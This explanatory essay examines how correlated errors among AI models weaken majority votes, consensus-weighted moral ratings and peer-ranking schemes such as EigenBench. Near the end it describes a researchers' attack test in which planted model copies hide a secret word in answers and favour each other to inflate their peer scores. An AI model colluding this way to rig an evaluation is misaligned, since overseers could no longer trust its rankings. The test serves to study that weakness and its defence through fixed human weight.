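The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent quantities of equal variance divides the variance by n. If k quantities of equal variance have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them divides the variance by only k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), so they count as that many independent ones. A panel of k voters therefore counts as k votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1. If the errors of X's three models have a correlation of 0.95, the models together count as about 1.03 votes. For a fixed positive r, the total never exceeds 1/r, however many voters are added.

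Karge illustrates correlation with an "opinion leader" model, in which each voter copies a leader's choice with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two votes is π². The correlation would therefore be 0.39 if every voter copied the same leader about 62 percent of the time.

Copying can reduce a panel's accuracy at much lower rates than that. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 70 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, only the voters who decide alone can be right, so correct votes are a majority only if (1 − π) × 0.7 is more than 0.5. If π is above 2/7, a correlation of about 0.08, a very large panel will be wrong whenever the leader is. It will therefore be right 70 percent of the time, the same as any single member.

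### How alike models' errors are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs from each of two collections, MNLI and SNLI. The models labeled the second sentence in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Another test, AlphaNLI, asked which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. In these tests, 100 people had already answered each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. Kohli also used RewardBench, in which the models picked the better of two chatbot answers.

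| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Best single model | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

(The last three columns give the share of correct answers.)

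On MNLI, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges, and their majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted for nine independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

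More sophisticated ways of counting the votes hardly helped. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. A method that estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7 percent. On AlphaNLI, that second method closed 10.5 percent of the gap between the panel's score and the prediction, but neither method raised the panel's score on SNLI or RewardBench. The best single model did better than any of these methods on three of the tests, but identifying that model also requires the answer key.

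Some of the correlation would arise even without copying or shared training. Kohli also drew ten human answers per item at random, and these counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, equivalent to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. The draws for each item were independent, so the shortfall from ten must come from the items. An ambiguous sentence leads many people away from the majority's answer, and the formula treats this as dependence. The models' correlations are still at least twice as high as people's. When Kohli allowed for ten levels of item difficulty, difficulty explained only 13.5 percent of the accuracy gap on MNLI.

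For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The typical correlation between runs of the same model was nearly 1, and taking the majority vote of three runs reduced the average loss from mistakes by only 0.001.

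Downloadable models from different families had correlations of about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't. Li and Hai assume that each model forms a hidden score for an item and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. Their figures are estimated correlations between these scores, so they aren't directly comparable to Kohli's lower figures. If each model approves half the items, a correlation of 0.6 between scores produces one of about 0.41 between yes-or-no votes, which is close to what Kohli found.

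Under this assumption, even an infinitely large panel keeps making mistakes. If each model is right with probability p and the scores have a correlation of ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the Thurstonian utility and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.6, the limit is 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single model. In the opinion-leader model, a large panel could be no better than one of its members. In this one it is somewhat better, so the benefit of a panel depends on how its members come to share errors as well as on how strongly they are correlated.

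Li and Hai mainly studied how many approvals a panel should require. A majority is the best threshold only in some circumstances. If wrongly approving something is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, the panel should require more approvals. Setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the paper's scale, and also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77. Requiring unanimity isn't always safest, because unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by most of the models if they resemble each other more in what they wrongly approve than in what they rightly approve.

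Both studies suggest that knowing which companies made two models is a poor guide to whether the models are independent. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family correlated at about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Li and Hai found no clear effect of being in the same family after allowing for ability and subject. Giving each company one vote would stop X from tripling its influence, but it would not make the remaining votes independent.

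### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar the answers were. In the main comparison, the average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may therefore offer less diversity than its size suggests. They mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but couldn't test either.

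In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and these score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas in response to the same request. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. A similarity of 0.75 may therefore mean little more than that two models were answering the same question.

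The objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The rest varied, and included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver. Neither paper collected people's answers, and people may also favor the river metaphor.

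For ethics, whether two models reach the same verdict matters more than whether they use similar wording. Two models could explain opposite views on euthanasia in nearly the same language, or reach the same view by different arguments, and these scores would not reliably distinguish the two cases.

### What agreement means for moral questions

The figures on effective votes don't apply directly to ethics, because the tasks behind them have answer keys. Without a key, nobody can tell whether nine models that agree are right or have all made the same mistake. Even Kohli's key for the sentence tasks is a vote among 100 people. Using a moral survey in the same way would show whether the models depart from majority opinion on the same questions, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure how often they are wrong. The evidence on models' values from Seror's similarity network and from Wang and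 colleagues' comparisons has the same limit, since neither involved correct answers.

If some moral questions have right answers, agreement could be evidence of what they are. Suppose nine independent judges, each right 70 percent of the time, all answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The odds that yes is correct become about 2,000 to 1. If the nine are worth only 2.18 independent votes, as on Kohli's main test, a rough calculation puts the odds at 6 to 1, which is still useful evidence but far from proof.

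The calculation assumes that the judges are better than chance. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the same unanimous yes from nine independent judges makes no the more likely answer, by about 38 to 1. Kohli could look up how accurate the models were on sentence pairs, but to measure their accuracy on moral questions, we would already have to know many of the right answers. We could test the models on cases that almost everyone considers settled, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but success on easy cases doesn't show that they are reliable on hard ones.

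The most worrying case is a moral error that models share because it was in their training text. If a company had trained nine models on the writings of a slave-owning society, the models might well have agreed that slavery was acceptable. Training 90 more on the same writings would have made the agreement look more impressive without adding any evidence. Adding one model trained on the writings of enslaved people would be more informative. For the same reason, agreement between models trained on very different texts, by people with different views, is better evidence than agreement between a larger number of similar models.

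Karge cites two debates about applying the jury theorem to AI ethics. One is about whether a system trained on many people's moral judgments could acquire moral expertise from the wisdom of crowds. The other is about whether the people affected or experts on ethics should decide how AI behaves. In both, critics doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold, and a system that found the right answers might still lack legitimacy among people who reasonably disagree with those answers.

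The jury theorem applies only if moral questions have right answers for the majority to converge on. If they don't, agreement among models shows that similar influences shaped them, such as the same books, similar guidelines for annotators or companies imitating each other's products. It may also show that nearly all the people behind the training data hold the same view. Such agreement can be useful in practice, since few people may object to a policy that every model accepts, but surveying people would test that directly.

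Some philosophers take a middle position and hold that the right answer is whatever people would accept after discussing the matter under fair conditions. On this view, agreement among models is evidence only to the extent that models can predict the result of such a discussion. Researchers could check how well models do this by holding some of the discussions and comparing the outcomes with the models' predictions.

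### Weighting models by their agreement with the rest

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* presents a method that gives more weight to models that agree with the rest. The models rated 42,501 dilemmas, summarised from Reddit posts, on a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable). They rated each dilemma five times, according to justice, virtue, deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism and common sense.

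The method assumes that every dilemma has a hidden label under each theory, either acceptable or unacceptable. It describes each model by two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1. One represents the ratings that the model gives when the hidden label is "acceptable", and the other represents those it gives when the label is "unacceptable". The estimation then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

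1. Use the current curves and all the models' ratings to calculate the probability that each dilemma is acceptable.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to recalculate the centre and width of each model's curves.

A model whose two curves are narrow and far apart has more influence, because its ratings distinguish clearly between the labels. Among the first four models, GPT-4o-mini agreed most with the consensus overall and Llama 2 13B agreed least.

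The first step multiplies the evidence from each model as if their ratings were independent. Suppose each of X's three models gives a rating that is three times as likely if the act is acceptable, while Y's and Z's ratings are three times as likely if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 3, or a 75 percent probability that the act is acceptable. Counting X's models as one gives odds of 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, or 25 percent. The second step makes the problem worse because it evaluates all the models against a consensus that X's models largely determined.

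To test the method, the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. When they averaged the ratings, the fake model agreed with the result more than any real model did, because its extreme answers moved the average most. Their own method gave it almost no weight. But a bias that several models share is harder to detect than random answers, because it makes the models agree, while random answers are unrelated to the other models' answers.

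Suppose, for example, that yes-or-no moral questions have right answers, and that X's three models share a bias that makes them give identical answers, which are right 60 percent of the time. Y's and Z's models are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of X's models and of each other.

| Model | Right answers | Agreement with the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Each of X's three | 60% | 100% |
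| Y's | 90% | 58% |
| Z's | 90% | 58% |

X's models share a bias and always form the majority, so they look perfectly reliable. Y's model agrees with them 58 percent of the time, when both are right (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). Any rule that rewards agreement with the majority will therefore give the most weight to the worst judges. The panel is right 60 percent of the time, although either of the other two models alone would be right 90 percent of the time.

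The researchers also retrained models that disagreed with the consensus. They adjusted only each model's internal representation of words such as "deontology" and a small added layer to bring its ratings closer to the consensus. On deontology, Llama 2 13B's agreement rose from 37.7 to 59.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. They interpret such gains as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. When they repeated this with a panel of four Llama models that agreed poorly with each other, the retrained model's agreement fell, which they attribute to the lack of a clear consensus.

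These results support the claim of coherence, which is all the researchers say they want to show. They don't show that the consensus is good, because a model can learn a prejudice as easily as a principle and apply it consistently. The researchers want to distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding, but their method can't do this. In the example with X's models, the method would select the two best judges for retraining.

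### When models choose whom to trust

EigenBench ranks models by how well they live up to a written set of values, such as kindness or conservatism. The models answer everyday questions and then judge each other's answers without knowing who wrote them. From these judgments, Chang and colleagues estimate T(i, j), the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best. They then look for scores t that satisfy

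t(j) = Σ t(i) × T(i, j)

so that a judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. One can imagine the models taking turns as judge, with each judge appointing the author of the best answer as its successor. A model's score is the share of the time it would spend as judge. The method relies on the premise that models which behave better by a given standard are also better at judging by it. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking.

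To test the method, 15 models judged each other's choices on science questions without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking was close to the true one (a rank correlation of 0.77). This shows that models can identify the better-informed among them on a subject where many of them are competent, but not that they would identify the kindest.

The kindness comparison set the models' ratings against those of seven people, some of whom helped write the paper. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.37, or 0.3133 if each person's distance of zero from themselves is included. The average distance between a person's ratings and a model's was 0.3130. On average, models were therefore at least as close to people as people were to each other, though seven people are too few to represent the public.

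Related models could still raise each other's scores. Suppose each of X's three models gives all three, including itself, a trust of 0.30 and gives Y's and Z's models 0.05 each, while Y's and Z's models trust all five equally. A plain average of the five judges' opinions gives X's models 78 percent of the total score. The EigenBench formula gives them 86 percent, because their high scores give their opinions more weight.

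Chang and colleagues looked for this effect in two ways. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a panel that included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's score rose by 13 points, from 1530 to 1543. But when Sonnet joined a panel that included Haiku, Haiku's score fell by 7 points. Both changes are small and they go in opposite directions, so this test gives no sign that the two models favoured each other.

The second test was a deliberate attack. Chang and colleagues added up to five identical copies of a model instructed to include a secret word in its answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The three honest participants' scores hardly changed, but the researchers had fixed their average in advance, so those scores could only have moved relative to each other. The copies didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that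 copies that followed them more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

Outside judges can limit this kind of mutual support. In a variant of the method, people's opinions have a fixed share of the weight, whether or not the models approve of those people. If a person who trusts all five models equally has half the weight in the example above, the combined score of X's models falls from 86 to 71 percent. The person may be biased too, but X can't change that person's influence by releasing more models.
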